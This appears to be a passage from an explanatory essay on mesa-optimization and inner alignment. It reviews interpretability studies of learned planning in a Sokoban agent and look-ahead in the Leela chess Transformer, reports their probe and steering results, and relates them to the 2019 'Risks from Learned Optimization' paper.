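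Memory is another factor on the 2019 list, because a system that can save intermediate results can compute for longer. This is how Huang and colleagues' chain-of-thought layer takes many gradient steps, although its training data included those steps. The experiments use random matrices, so they can't test another factor, the presence of people in the environment. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a system that models human decisions could reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization.

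"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) also suggested building the optimization in by hand and letting training supply only the objective, which might reduce the benefit of a learned optimizer elsewhere in the system. The mesa-layer is close to this proposal, and reactions on the forums were mixed. One commenter joked that capabilities researchers had finally created the mesa-layer from the paper that was written as a warning. Another was more hopeful, preferring an inner optimizer that engineers design and understand to one that emerges mysteriously. A third doubted that the layer would give much control over what the whole network optimizes for.

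That doubt seems right, since training still determines what the regression is about. A more practical suggestion was that the pairs in such a layer form an internal training set. If researchers learn to remove unwanted behaviour by removing the influence of certain training examples, they may have to adapt the method to this internal set, or could perhaps edit the set directly. Nobody in the discussion had tested either idea.

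### Learned planning in Sokoban

Game-playing networks are closer to what the 2019 paper described, because they choose actions. The best-understood case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

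Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted these directions far better from the network's internal state than from the raw board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and they improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

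Probes alone can't show that the network uses the information they find. To test this, the team built levels with a short and a long route and added the probes' direction vectors to the network's state to make it plan the long one. When they added the vectors at the last layer, the agent took the long walking route in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box the long way round in 80.6 per cent. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker, since it consists largely of examples in which the agent replaces a route that doesn't work with one that does.

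Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Individual channels of its state hold the plan. High activity at a square means that a box there will go in that channel's direction. The weights between channels extend a path by a square or so at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which the same weights pass back along the path until the dead end disappears. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

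When the team erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The team also improved the network by hand. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

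Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and say that in-context regression "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". Their network meets the first two clauses of the 2019 definition better than a regression layer does, because it holds competing routes at once and discards some of them. Whether it meets the third clause is still debatable. They compare the channel activity to a value function, an estimate of how much reward an action will lead to, but the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score. The network gets its goal from the target squares on the board, much as a regression layer gets its data from the prompt.

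The learned objective also differs slightly from the training objective. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the channels don't record path length. The agent prefers short routes only because they usually connect box and target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The mismatch is benign, but it concerns an agent's behavior, which the regression examples do not.

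Results from this network may not generalize, because its design suits this kind of search unusually well: its state has the same grid layout as the board, and it reuses its layers many times. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different architecture and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess Transformer

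The Transformer in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, is a point of comparison. It plays strongly even when it picks moves without external search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reported that the network represents future moves internally. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, summarize three of its findings for puzzles with one clearly best line. Altering the network's representation of the square where the player's second move in that line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Blocking certain attention heads that carry information back from that square also had an unusually large effect on that choice. Finally, a probe could predict the second move.

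This shows look-ahead of a few moves but doesn't prove a general search. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network trained to play chess well without outside help would have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's training complicates the comparison, because it rewards the network for matching the choices of an external tree search without being given the steps.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied how a Leela network chooses between moves. They split its attention layers and MLPs into simpler features and traced which ones raise or lower the probability of a move. Different candidate moves had largely separate pathways that ran in parallel. In one position White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8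 per cent for a pawn capture. They traced the checkmate's low probability to features that put too much weight on defence.

The location of such a computation may also vary. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a chess network with fixed weights relies on deeper layers at higher skill levels. A circuit researchers find under one condition may therefore not be the one the network uses under another.

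The most useful result for inner alignment comes from chess puzzles that the network gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues read out a move from every layer and found thousands of "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Nearly half end in checkmate. The look-ahead was working in these positions too, by the same three tests, and in 97 per cent of them the network's own estimate of the winner favoured the position after the correct move. A preference for safe moves in the late layers changed the answer. Pushing the network's activations against that preference recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten solutions.

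In a single linear self-attention layer, the inner algorithm's answer is the output, so anyone who knows the algorithm can predict the behaviour. In the chess network, the look-ahead is one of several influences on the move, and the others sometimes override it. In those cases, someone who had found the look-ahead and correctly worked out what it favours would still have predicted the wrong move.
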